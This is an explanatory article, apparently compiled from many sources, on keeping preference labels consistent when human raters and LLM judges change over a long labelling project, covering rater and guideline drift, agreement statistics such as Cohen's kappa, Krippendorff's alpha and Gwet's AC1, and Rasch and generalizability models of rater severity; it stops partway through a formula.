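# Keeping Rotating Human Raters and LLM Judges Consistent in Preference Labelling

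## What it means to apply the same standard

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them partly on human judgement. A person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better. This record is a preference label. Some of this work now goes to an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the same prompt and responses, along with instructions for choosing between them. A developer may collect more than a million labels over several months. In that time, raters leave and others join, newer judge models replace older ones, and the instructions change. The developer may still use all the labels in the same training run, as though one person had given them all at one time.

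Checking whether preference labels from different human raters and LLM judges reflect one standard is a measurement problem, which examination boards also face whenever they hire new markers. In AI development, the labels determine what a model learns to treat as a good reply. If the standard changes halfway through labelling, the model learns an unintended mix of the old and new standards.

### From a prompt to a trained model

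*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) described an early version of the labelling pipeline in detail. The model summarised Reddit posts. The researchers drew pairs of summaries from several sources, including the current model and earlier ones, and sent them to raters in large batches. Raters marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

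The researchers then trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a post and a summary and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the network until the summary the rater preferred tends to get the higher score, and the gap between two scores gives a probability that a rater would choose the first summary over the second. Finally, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its summaries score higher. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. The cycle can then repeat with samples from the improved model.

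A reward model of this kind has no information about who gave a label, or when. If two raters choose different responses from the same pair, it learns to score the responses about equally. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on every label they had collected so far. Meta did the same for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but it also used a second training method that learns directly from the pairs, and for that it kept only the latest batches. If the raters' standard changed partway through, the reward model would learn a mix of the old and new standards, while the second method would learn almost entirely the new one. Meta's raters also marked one of four strengths of preference, and Meta discarded the pairs they called close. If raters become more reluctant to call a response "better" rather than "slightly better", different pairs enter the training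 data even when the raters still prefer the same responses.

Raters and judge models apply a guideline, meaning written instructions, a rubric or a set of principles. The guideline rarely contains the whole standard. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but told raters that there were no firm rules for trading one off against another and that they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

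### Why raters and judges change

OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document reported in Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). On one of them, Project Lily, hundreds of people rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users (Cox, *Inside 'Project Lily'*, 2026). They summarise what the user was trying to do and then score several replies from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

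The raters or judges at work in one period form a panel, and panels turn over for ordinary commercial reasons. Contracts end, sometimes for everyone at once. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reported that the outsourcing firm Sama made more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi redundant in April 2026 after Meta ended its engagement there. Employers also dismiss individual raters, and two of Cox's sources knew of contractors who had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. New kinds of task also bring in different raters. The Decoder reported that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, laid off about 500 employees, including a third of its annotation team, and said it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold in fields such as science, medicine and finance. Even when the list of raters stays the same, the people working at any given time can change, because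 many are freelancers. Nieman Lab profiled one who scores chatbot replies against a rubric whenever she can fit it in, mostly in half-hour blocks.

LLM judges change for other reasons. When a supplier releases a new version or withdraws an old one, the developer has to move its labelling to a different version. Engineers also edit the judge's prompt, which may change the labels even though the model is the same. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) presents a method that first reruns an identical prompt to see whether the labels repeat, and then reruns paraphrases of it. Replacing human raters with an LLM judge is also a change of panel, and a drastic one. According to Tom's Hardware, Google was reportedly developing a model to rate responses when some 200 of its contract workers, many of them raters with advanced degrees, lost their jobs.

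### One pair, two verdicts

Suppose a user forgot the morning dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and asks in the afternoon what to do. One response is direct: "Take it now, skip it if the next dose is close, and never take two together." The other is cautious: "The right step depends on your dose and your health, so ring a pharmacist or doctor first." Panel 1 prefers the direct answer, and six months later panel 2 prefers the cautious one. These responses are invented, but raters do judge similar ones. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* described an example from Google's internal training documents in which contractors judged lisinopril dosage advice from Bard, the company's chatbot at the time.

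Raters may follow the same written rule and still disagree. OpenAI's instructions to raters, excerpted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. They made an exception for a response that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a high-stakes domain such as medical advice. The lisinopril question is medical, so the exception does not apply, and a rater who sees a small risk in the direct answer should choose the cautious one. But a rater who considers the direct answer accurate and safe will choose it under the same rule because it is more useful.

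At least four explanations could account for the difference between the two panels' judgements, and a fifth is possible if the panels judged similar pairs rather than the same pair. A developer who picks the wrong explanation will choose a remedy that has no effect or does harm.

The two panels may have disagreed by chance. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data, and the project usually collected only one label per comparison. If 60% of all eligible raters favour the direct answer in both periods, and one rater decides for each panel, the panels will contradict each other 48% of the time even though nobody's standard has changed. A majority vote among three raters per panel lowers this only to 46%, and getting it down to 4% takes about a hundred raters per panel. If chance is the cause, the remedy is more labels, and retraining the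 raters would waste money. Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough labels, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Extra labels help less when raters act in bad faith. One contractor told Cox of choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output.

The panels may also contain a different mix of people. Perhaps panel 1 was made up of generalists who like a quick answer, and panel 2 of nurses who have seen drug interactions go wrong. Their labels could differ even if every rater were perfectly consistent, so the developer has to decide whose judgement the label should represent, and recruit or weight raters accordingly. Training the nurses to match the old labels would only teach them to set aside what they know. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) proposes repeating the same labelling task at different times and with different pools of raters,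 to distinguish differences between pools from changes over time. Contractors who secretly paste their items into a chatbot also change the mix, and no record of who was on the panel would show it.

Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater or panel judges, while the text of the guideline stays the same. A simple example would be a member of panel 1 who stayed on, read six months of confident but mistaken medical answers, and now prefers the cautious reply. Stiennon and colleagues worried about drift, so most of their batches included comparisons between summaries from a supervised baseline (a model trained without preference labels) and summaries that people had written. They tracked how often raters favoured one source over the other, and the rate stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the average judgement was stable, though opposite changes in different raters would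 cancel out. A change in the rate would not have shown whether existing raters had changed or new ones had joined, and the project's term "labeler drift" covered both. Calibration is the remedy for drift in raters who stay. They label examples whose verdicts the developer has already fixed, and learn where they departed from those verdicts and why. An anchor set, a fixed set of items that every new panel labels again, can show when calibration is due.

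Guideline drift is a change in the standard itself, either because someone rewrites the text or because its accepted reading changes. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reports that Google's contractor GlobalLogic once told raters to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, but later told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the gap. That revision could reverse the lisinopril label, even though it doesn't concern caution or directness, because people without medical knowledge would start to rate the pair. A change in the accepted reading can be harder to notice. For example, a supervisor might answer a question in the raters' chat room by ruling that all dosing advice is high-stakes and belongs with a pharmacist, which would give panel 2 a new rule that isn't in any document.

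Guideline drift may be intentional. OpenAI's reviewers on Project Lily work towards set targets, such as less flattery and more restrained language, and a new target like these is meant to make some older labels obsolete. The developer should then relabel or drop the old data, which is far easier if each label records the guideline version it was made under. Calibrating panel 2 back to panel 1 would undo the revision. If nobody intended the change, the developer should fix the guideline with a clearer rule or a precedent, which is a past decision shown to raters as guidance for similar cases.

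The remaining explanation, harder items, cannot account for a reversal on an identical pair. But projects seldom label the same pair twice. More often, panel 2 gets the same question with fresh answers from a newer model. The new cautious answer may be much better than the old one, explaining what to do about a late dose as well as when to ring the pharmacist, so a rater could well switch to it without changing standards. *Llama 2* (2023) reports this kind of change in items over Meta's 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, the share of pairs that raters marked as negligibly different or unsure rose sharply, because they increasingly had to choose between two good responses. Difficulty can also have a large effect on agreement. In the summarisation project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for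 the most proficient on the easiest. It is therefore sensible to compare panels on the same items, or at least on items of similar difficulty, before blaming the raters.

In a live project, these causes occur together. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly retraining chat models in a running product, tested reward models on batches of labels collected after their training data. The reward models correctly predicted 55–60% of the later labels on fixed chats and 50–55% on interactive ones, where chance is 50%. The paper concludes that each batch holds relatively distinct preference patterns, but prediction scores alone cannot show whether the people, the standard or the conversations had changed.

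The same causes apply to an LLM judge, in a different form. Its judgments can vary by chance because text generation is partly random. A model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier items cannot become tired or more cautious, so it should not drift as human raters do, unless the supplier changes the model without changing its name. Switching to a new version is like replacing the whole panel at once, and editing the prompt is a form of guideline drift.

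### Agreement, stability and correctness

People use "consistent" to describe three different goals, and labels can meet one without meeting the others. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same label to the same item. Stability is whether an item gets the same label on two occasions. For a single rater or judge, it is measured by test-retest consistency, the share of items that get the same label the second time. For successive panels, it means that they reach the same collective verdict. Correctness is whether the label is what it ought to be.

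If nine in ten members of panel 1 choose the direct answer and nine in ten members of panel 2 choose the cautious one, agreement is high within each panel, but the verdict is not stable between them. Checking agreement panel by panel would miss the change. A panel can also split 60 to 40 today and again in six months. Its verdict is stable even though its members disagree, and the disagreement may be worth keeping, since users might divide the same way. A raw agreement figure also doesn't mean much by itself. Two raters who toss coins over pairs of responses will agree half the time, so researchers often use coefficients that correct for chance.

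Judging whether a label is correct requires a reference from outside the panel. For part of the lisinopril pair, a pharmacist or the leaflet in the box can settle whether a late dose is safe. Whether a chatbot should state this outright or send the user to the pharmacist depends on how the chatbot ought to behave, and the only available reference for that may be what the developer wants. Stiennon and colleagues openly defined a good summary by their own judgement and scored raters by how often they agreed with the researchers. On one subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the reference was no more consistent than the raters it was used to score. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, but this doesn't show whether their judgements improved,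 because people can talk one another into a mistake.

Raters can agree with each other and stay consistent over time but still be wrong. Popular Science reported that Google's guidelines for some Bard tasks let raters grade answers from current knowledge or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check. Two raters who rely on the same mistaken web page about lisinopril will give the same label, and may well give it again six months later. An LLM judge can repeat an error on a larger scale. If it favours the longer of two responses regardless of content, it may do so on every rerun, and a second copy of the same model will give the same verdict.

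## Statistics of agreement and what they miss

Correcting an agreement rate for chance requires an estimate of how much agreement chance alone would produce, and statisticians have proposed several ways to make that estimate. The resulting coefficients are similar when raters use both labels about equally often, but differ widely when one label is rare, as "unsafe" usually is in a batch of chatbot replies. None of them can show whether two panels apply the same standard unless both have labelled some of the same items.

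### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters label the same 100 pairs of responses, choosing A or B each time.

| Table 1 | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| Rater 1: B | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Percent agreement is 72%, since the labels match on 40 + 32 of the 100 items.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares this figure with the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same overall rates of A and B but ignored the responses. Rater 1 chose A 56% of the time and rater 2 chose it 52% of the time, so they would both choose A on 0.56 × 0.52 = 29% of items and both choose B on 0.44 × 0.48 = 21%. Expected agreement is just over 50%. With $p_o$ for observed and $p_e$ for expected agreement, kappa is the gain over the baseline divided by the largest possible gain:

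$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.72 - 0.5024}{1 - 0.5024} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If both labels are equally common, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $2p_o - 1$. Preference labels are split almost evenly whenever the developer shuffles which response appears first, and kappa then adds little to percent agreement.

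### When few raters see each item

Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters to label every item. Fleiss' kappa (1971) allows any fixed number of labels per item, and different items can have different raters. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of labels that match. For example, if two raters out of three choose A, one pair in three matches. Observed agreement is the average of these shares. The baseline pools everyone's labels and is $p_e = \sum_k \pi_k^2$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of all labels that are $k$. In Table 1, the pooled share of A is 54%, and Fleiss' kappa is again 0.44.

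Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from the analysis of texts and media, starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Items can have different numbers of labels. An item with $m$ labels has $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs, each with weight $1/(m-1)$, so it counts in proportion to its number of labels. An item with a single label is excluded. The distance can be chosen to suit the scale. For a choice between A and B, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ, while for ratings from one to five it can grow with the gap between them.

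For two-way labels, the choice between Fleiss' kappa and alpha barely affects the result. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) showed in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that with $R$ labels on each of $N$ items, alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa by exactly $(1-\kappa_F)/NR$. With three labels on each of 100 items and a kappa of 0.6, the difference is about 0.001.

The choice of agreement statistic should depend on the project's design. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when all raters see all items, and Krippendorff's alpha when they don't. Strictly, Fleiss' formula needs only an equal number of labels per item, but a rotating panel rarely achieves even that because people leave halfway through a batch, so alpha fits such a panel best. In Kraus and Kroll's own survey, 80 people each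 judged about ten of 50 questions, and alpha was 0.21.

Comparisons with only one label contribute nothing to alpha, and most comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' project had only one. The developer has to send a subset to two or more raters, and should choose it at random, because if only the hard items get a second label, alpha describes agreement only on those items.

### High agreement, low kappa

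Now suppose two raters mark 100 single responses as safe or unsafe.

| Table 2 | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Agreement rises to 92%, yet kappa falls to 0.29. Two raters who each flagged 6% of items at random would already agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 89% of them. These raters exceeded that baseline by only about 3 of the possible 11 percentage points. Statisticians call this pattern the kappa paradox. Fleiss' kappa and alpha behave the same way, whereas Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed for such data, is 0.91.

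| Statistic | Table 1 | Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 72% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that kappa overstates chance. In Gwet's model a rater either knows the right label or guesses, and two raters agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses. A guess between two labels matches the other rater's label half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly they spread their labels. If $\pi$ is the average share of one label, then $4\pi(1-\pi)$ is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly all the labels are the same. Half of this is the baseline:

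$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

For $q$ labels, the general form of chance agreement is $p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$, and AC1 is again $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. In Table 2, $p_e$ is 0.11 and AC1 is 0.91. The weak step is the estimate of guessing, which rises as labels split more evenly, because raters may also split their labels evenly when half of the items really are unsafe.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, pointed out that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is how often two unrelated raters would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given rate of agreement it rises as one label gets rarer. In their example, two raters each call 90% of items positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. They never agree on a negative, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. The same weakness affects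 Table 2, where two raters who flagged 6% of items without reading them would be expected to reach an AC1 of 0.87, close to the 0.91 of the raters who read the items.

Gwet also ran a simulation in which 95% of subjects had the trait in question and each rater guessed 5% of the time. Kappa fell short of the true reliability by 32–39%, and AC1 by less than 1%. Vach and Gerke seem right to object that Gwet defined the true reliability using the same model of guessing that underlies AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closer to it.

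The two figures can diverge widely in practice. Kraus and Kroll compared two classifiers that decide which questions a workplace chatbot should refuse. On 7,795 questions, one classifier flagged 87 and the other 1,052. They agreed on 87% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.09. Gwet's formula applied to the same counts gives 0.85, which looks reassuring even though one classifier flagged about twelve times as many questions as the other.

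But kappa also has a serious fault, because it depends on how common each label is. Table 2 shows the labels two raters would produce if each was right 96% of the time, their errors were independent and equally likely on safe and unsafe responses, and only about 2% of the responses were truly unsafe. If half the responses were unsafe, the same raters would still agree 92% of the time, but kappa would be 0.84. Kappa could therefore fall simply because a model had become safer, and a developer tracking it from month to month could wrongly conclude that the raters had become less reliable.

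Kappa also depends on how the developer names the labels. Suppose the raters in Table 2 were choosing between a new model and an old one, and they preferred the new model 94% of the time. Kappa is 0.29 if the labels are "new" and "old". If the developer places the two responses at random and records the same choices as "left" and "right", both labels become about equally common and kappa rises to about 0.84. The 0.84 figure is more relevant to training a reward model, which needs to learn which response won. The 0.29 figure is useful for checking whether raters can pick out the few pairs in which the old model did better.

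For a safety label, which is meant to find rare bad replies, kappa's low value is the more useful warning. The two raters in Table 2 flagged ten responses between them, but both flagged only two of these. Researchers differ on which statistics to report. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that assumes all labels are equally likely. With two labels, PABAK is $2p_o - 1$, so it adds no information to raw agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator had used a single label throughout. Such data cannot show whether that annotator would have recognised the other label, even if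 AC1 is high.

### Ties and strength of preference

When raters may also call a pair a tie, percent agreement depends on how the developer handles ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), two LLM judges gave the same verdict on 66% of comparisons when ties counted as a third label, but on 82% of those that neither judge called a tie. Rao and Callison-Burch examined a similar choice for judges that can answer "cannot assess". For one set of 100 judgements, kappa was 0.42 without the unassessed items, 0.39 with those answers recoded as "not met", and 0.37 with them kept as a third label.

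Leaving out ties is risky in a long project because the share of ties can rise, as it did during the work on Llama 2. Agreement is then measured on a shrinking and probably easier share of the pairs. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the rate of ties and abstentions as a result in its own right, and note that a change in abstentions is often the first visible sign of an unstable prompt or a shift in the items. Forbidding ties also causes problems. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* criticises rating tasks that force a single choice where several ratings would be reasonable. A rater who finds two responses equally good must then pick one arbitrarily, and that pick looks like a real preference in the data.

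Labels that record strength of preference need a coefficient that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Alpha can do this through its distance function, and weighted kappa through a table of penalties. Suppose a developer scores labels from −2 (B much better) through 0 (tie) to +2 (A much better) and squares the gaps. The penalty is then 1 for "A slightly better" against "A much better". It is 4 both for "A slightly better" against "B slightly better" and for "A much better" against "tie", although only the first of these two reverses the winner that the reward model will learn. It is safer to report agreement on the winner separately from agreement on strength, and to publish the penalties.

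Ordered ratings can be as skewed as safety labels. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave nearly every item 4 or 5 out of 5, and weighted kappa was low. The paper relied on AC2, which extends AC1 to ordered scales. On another measure, the annotators' counts were well spread, and weighted kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91.

Judges who give different scores may disagree about which responses are better, or only about how generously to mark. Comparing alpha with a rank correlation can help distinguish the two, since a judge who takes a point off every response lowers alpha but keeps the same ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector tasks, made this comparison for three LLM judges and found that the two statistics were nearly identical. Strictness (called severity in measurement theory) therefore did not explain the low agreement on some of its metrics.

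### Margins of error and cut-offs

With 100 items, all of these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% agreement in Table 1 runs from about 63% to 81%, and the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of 0.26 to 0.61. For Table 2, the kappa interval is −0.07 to 0.65. The two kappa intervals overlap so much that these data don't establish that kappa is lower in Table 2. If both raters had labelled one of the eight disputed responses unsafe, kappa in Table 2 would have been 0.42 instead of 0.29.

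Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times, recomputes the agreement coefficient each time and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. They advise redrawing whole items rather than single decisions. A judge that misreads a response may get several rubric scores wrong together, and treating those scores as independent makes the margin of error too small.

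Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* showed that the variance formula several software packages use for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals. Fleiss had derived the formula for the case in which raters agree no more often than expected by chance.

Rotation adds another source of error. Gwet (2008) observed in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that the published variance formulas accounted for the sampling of items but not of raters. Intervals based on those formulas show how much kappa might change if the same people labelled other items, but a developer with a rotating panel wants to know how much it might change with newly hired raters. Resampling raters as well as items would be a natural remedy, though five raters provide limited information about the next five.

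In 1977 Landis and Koch called kappas of 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but recommended them to practitioners anyway. Researchers now also apply the bands to other coefficients. *RupeeBias* (2026), for example, uses them to describe its PABAK values as almost perfect. Vach and Gerke warn against applying them to AC1, which tends to be much higher than kappa on the same data.

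Users of alpha follow a separate convention of relying on data at 0.8 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. *RECOM* (2026), for example, reports that its three LLM judges exceeded the 0.8 threshold for relevancy and faithfulness. The convention is meant for people who don't know how much harm a mistaken conclusion would do, but a developer can often estimate that.

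A fixed cut-off also does not account for differences between tasks. If two raters are each right 85% of the time and their errors are random, kappa is 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.69 with ten. For balanced A or B labels, a kappa of 0.8 requires 90% agreement. The researchers in Stiennon et al., whose judgements set the standard, agreed 73% of the time and would have fallen short. A more useful benchmark is the agreement careful raters reach on the same items after training.

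### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on LLM judges and found that the papers almost never presented their handling of ties and invalid answers as a deliberate choice. They also warned against treating equivalent statistics as corroboration. For two-way labels, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation all have the same value, so reporting three of them provides no more evidence than reporting one.

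Their checklist of what to report includes raw agreement alongside kappa, the type of scale, the treatment of ties, the table of counts behind the coefficient, and how the results were averaged. Suppose a rubric has an easy criterion that applies to 80% of items, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that applies to 5%, with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all decisions gives about 0.85, while averaging the two criteria gives 0.55. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how well models handle new Korean words, follows this advice. Its judge matched a human expert on 81% of 150 judgements overall, but on 91% for answers based on the word alone and 72% for definitions based on examples of usage.

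The table of counts is the most useful item for anyone concerned about a changing standard. Suppose two pairs of raters each screen 100 replies. In the first pair, both raters flag 30 replies, 15 of them the same. In the second, a lenient rater flags 15 and a strict rater flags those 15 and another 30. Both pairs agree on 70 replies, and Fleiss' kappa, alpha and AC1 are identical for the two pairs, although only the second shows a clear difference in strictness. Cohen's kappa is higher for the second pair (0.35, against 0.29 for the first), because raters who flag at different rates are expected to agree less often by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest comparing kappa with phi, the ordinary correlation for two-way labels, since the two are equal only when both raters flag at the same rate. The gap between them is zero for the first pair and 0.11 for the second. It is simpler to check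 the direction of the disagreements in the table, since all 30 in the second pair are replies that only the strict rater flagged.

### Two panels that agree only with themselves

Measuring agreement within each panel can miss a change of standard between panels, as the lisinopril pair showed, even when the measure corrects for chance. Suppose there are 100 similar medical questions, each with a direct answer and a cautious one. On 60 of them, one answer is plainly better and both panels favour it. On the other 40, the choice depends on how much the rater values caution, and panel 1 favours the direct answer while panel 2 favours the cautious one. If every rater departs from their panel's view on a random 5% of items, two members of the same panel will agree about 90% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.81. Two members of different panels will agree only about 58% of the time, for a kappa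 of about 0.16. If the panels label separate batches, the developer can measure only the agreement within each panel.

Pooling the two batches can make the problem worse. If panel 1 called every response safe and panel 2 called every response unsafe, each on its own items, alpha for the combined data would be exactly 1, which means perfect reliability. This is because labels of the same item would never differ, while the pool would contain both labels.

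High agreement within a panel can also come from a bad rule. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence in which the researchers focused so much on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. LLM judges can also agree for poor reasons. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on how well AI agents use software tools, the average agreement between judges was 79% (kappa 0.42) when they saw the correct answer and 93% (kappa 0.56) when they didn't. The paper attributes the higher agreement to a prompt that pushed the judges towards the same few verdicts, not to genuine consensus.

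To compare two panels, the developer needs both to label some of the same items, which should resemble their ordinary work. The developer should compare the agreement between the panels with the agreement within each, since even two halves of one panel would not agree perfectly. With 100 shared items, the comparison would clearly show a drop from 90% to 58%, but reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take several hundred.

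## Models of rater severity and the linking of successive panels

Once two panels have labelled some of the same items, the developer can estimate how much their labels differ and whether a correction would remove the difference. Examination boards usually do this by estimating each rater's severity, or strictness, together with the quality of the work. The method was designed for scores on a scale, such as one to five, and only part of it applies to choices between two responses.

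### The many-facet Rasch model

Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, devised the original model for tests in which only the candidate and the question matter. In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended it to further influences, or facets, such as the rater. Let $P_{nijk}$ be the probability that response $n$ gets score $k$ on criterion $i$ from rater $j$. Then

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

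The left side is the log-odds, in logits, of score $k$ against the score just below it. If the rating is one of these two scores, the chance that it is the higher one is 50% at 0 logits, 73% at 1 logit and 27% at −1 logit.

On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion, $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, and the threshold $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from a score of $k-1$ to $k$. Criteria can differ in difficulty; for example, a high score may be harder to earn for accuracy than for fluency. If raters give 4s freely but seldom give 5s, $\tau_4$ is low and $\tau_5$ is high.

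Suppose a response has quality 1.0, the criterion has difficulty 0, and the step from 3 to 4 has a threshold of 0.5. For a lenient rater with severity −0.5, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.0, so a rating that is either 3 or 4 has a 73% chance of being a 4. For a strict rater with severity 1.0, the log-odds are −0.5 and the chance is 38%.

Software finds the values that make the recorded scores most probable. Only differences between the terms matter, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, often by setting the average severity to zero. This gives an estimate of each response's quality, adjusted for the rater's severity. The analyst can convert the estimate back into a "fair" score, the score a rater of average severity would have given.

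In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes applied the model to essays from TestDaF, a German language examination. The 18 raters were extensively trained, yet their severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the spread in the candidates' ability. Raw averages hid much of this variation. Two raters averaged 3.48 and 3.45 and looked equally strict, but one had marked weaker essays. Their fair averages, which adjust for this difference, were 3.94 and 3.15 on a scale with a top score of 5. Eckes writes that training can make each rater more consistent but is unlikely to bring their severities close enough together, which is the main argument for adjusting scores afterwards.

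Adjustment works only for raters whose severity is consistent. Fit statistics identify erratic raters by comparing each rater's scores with the model's predictions. The model also assumes that the remaining errors are independent once quality, difficulty and severity are accounted for. *Violation of conditional independence in the many-facets Rasch model* (2021) describes several ways this assumption can fail, for example when the score on one task depends on the score for the previous task.

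### Severity that changes over time

The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole project. If a rater begins leniently and ends strictly, the estimate falls in between and is wrong for both the early and the late ratings. Because examiners' severity can change within days, statisticians have added time to the model. The simplest version subtracts one extra term per period, which captures a shift common to all raters but not a change in one of them. A fuller version replaces $\rho_j$ with $\rho_{jt}$, a separate severity for each rater in each period. This needs much more data, since the estimate for a rater who scored 20 items in a week uses only those 20 items.

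A Markov version makes better use of thin data by assuming that a rater's severity is probably close to what it was in the previous period:

$$\rho_{jt} \sim N(\rho_{j,t-1},\ \sigma_j^2)$$

For each rater, the model estimates $\sigma_j$, the typical size of a change in severity between periods. A large $\sigma_j$ identifies a rater prone to drift. If $\sigma_j$ is 0.1, severity will usually move by less than 0.2 logits between periods, so the model attributes a few harsh scores mostly to noise. If it is 0.5, the same scores shift the severity estimate much further.

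This assumption suits gradual change. It works less well when a developer rewrites the guideline, because the model tends to treat a sudden jump as a gradual shift. It also does not link ratings across a change of staff, because a new rater has no previous period and the departed rater's severity is no guide to the replacement's.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) models changes within a rater's sequence of items. A rater's severity towards the current item depends on the quality of the item just before it, through a coefficient specific to each rater. If the coefficient is positive, the rater judges an ordinary response more harshly after an excellent one. The model also includes a smooth curve, averaged over all raters, for discrimination, meaning how sharply the scores separate good work from poor. Discrimination might rise as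 raters warm up and fall as they tire. Neither addition represents a slow trend in severity, so a developer worried about months of drift would still want something like the Markov version. To use either model, the developer has to record when each rater gave each score, and in what order.

### Variance from items, raters and occasions

Before estimating each rater's severity, a developer may want to know how much raters affect scores overall. Generalizability theory provides a way to measure this by dividing the variance of scores among its sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and LLM raters of an exam in Chinese, and contrasts it with classical test theory, which combines all error into a single term.

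Suppose several raters score the same responses on several occasions, and the total variance is 1. The figures below are invented.

| Source of variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.50 | Some responses are better than others |
| Raters | 0.10 | Some raters are stricter throughout |
| Occasions | 0.02 | Everyone is stricter in some periods |
| Items × raters | 0.20 | Raters disagree about particular responses |
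| Items × occasions | 0.03 | Some responses do better in some periods |
| Raters × occasions | 0.05 | Individual raters change in severity |
| Remainder | 0.10 | Three-way differences and random error |

Estimating these shares is called a G study. Drift that affects everyone appears under occasions, and drift in individuals under raters × occasions. A D study then predicts how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of raters and occasions. If the developer only wants to rank responses that all went to the same raters, severity affects every response equally and drops out. With $n_R$ raters and $n_O$ occasions, the generalizability coefficient is

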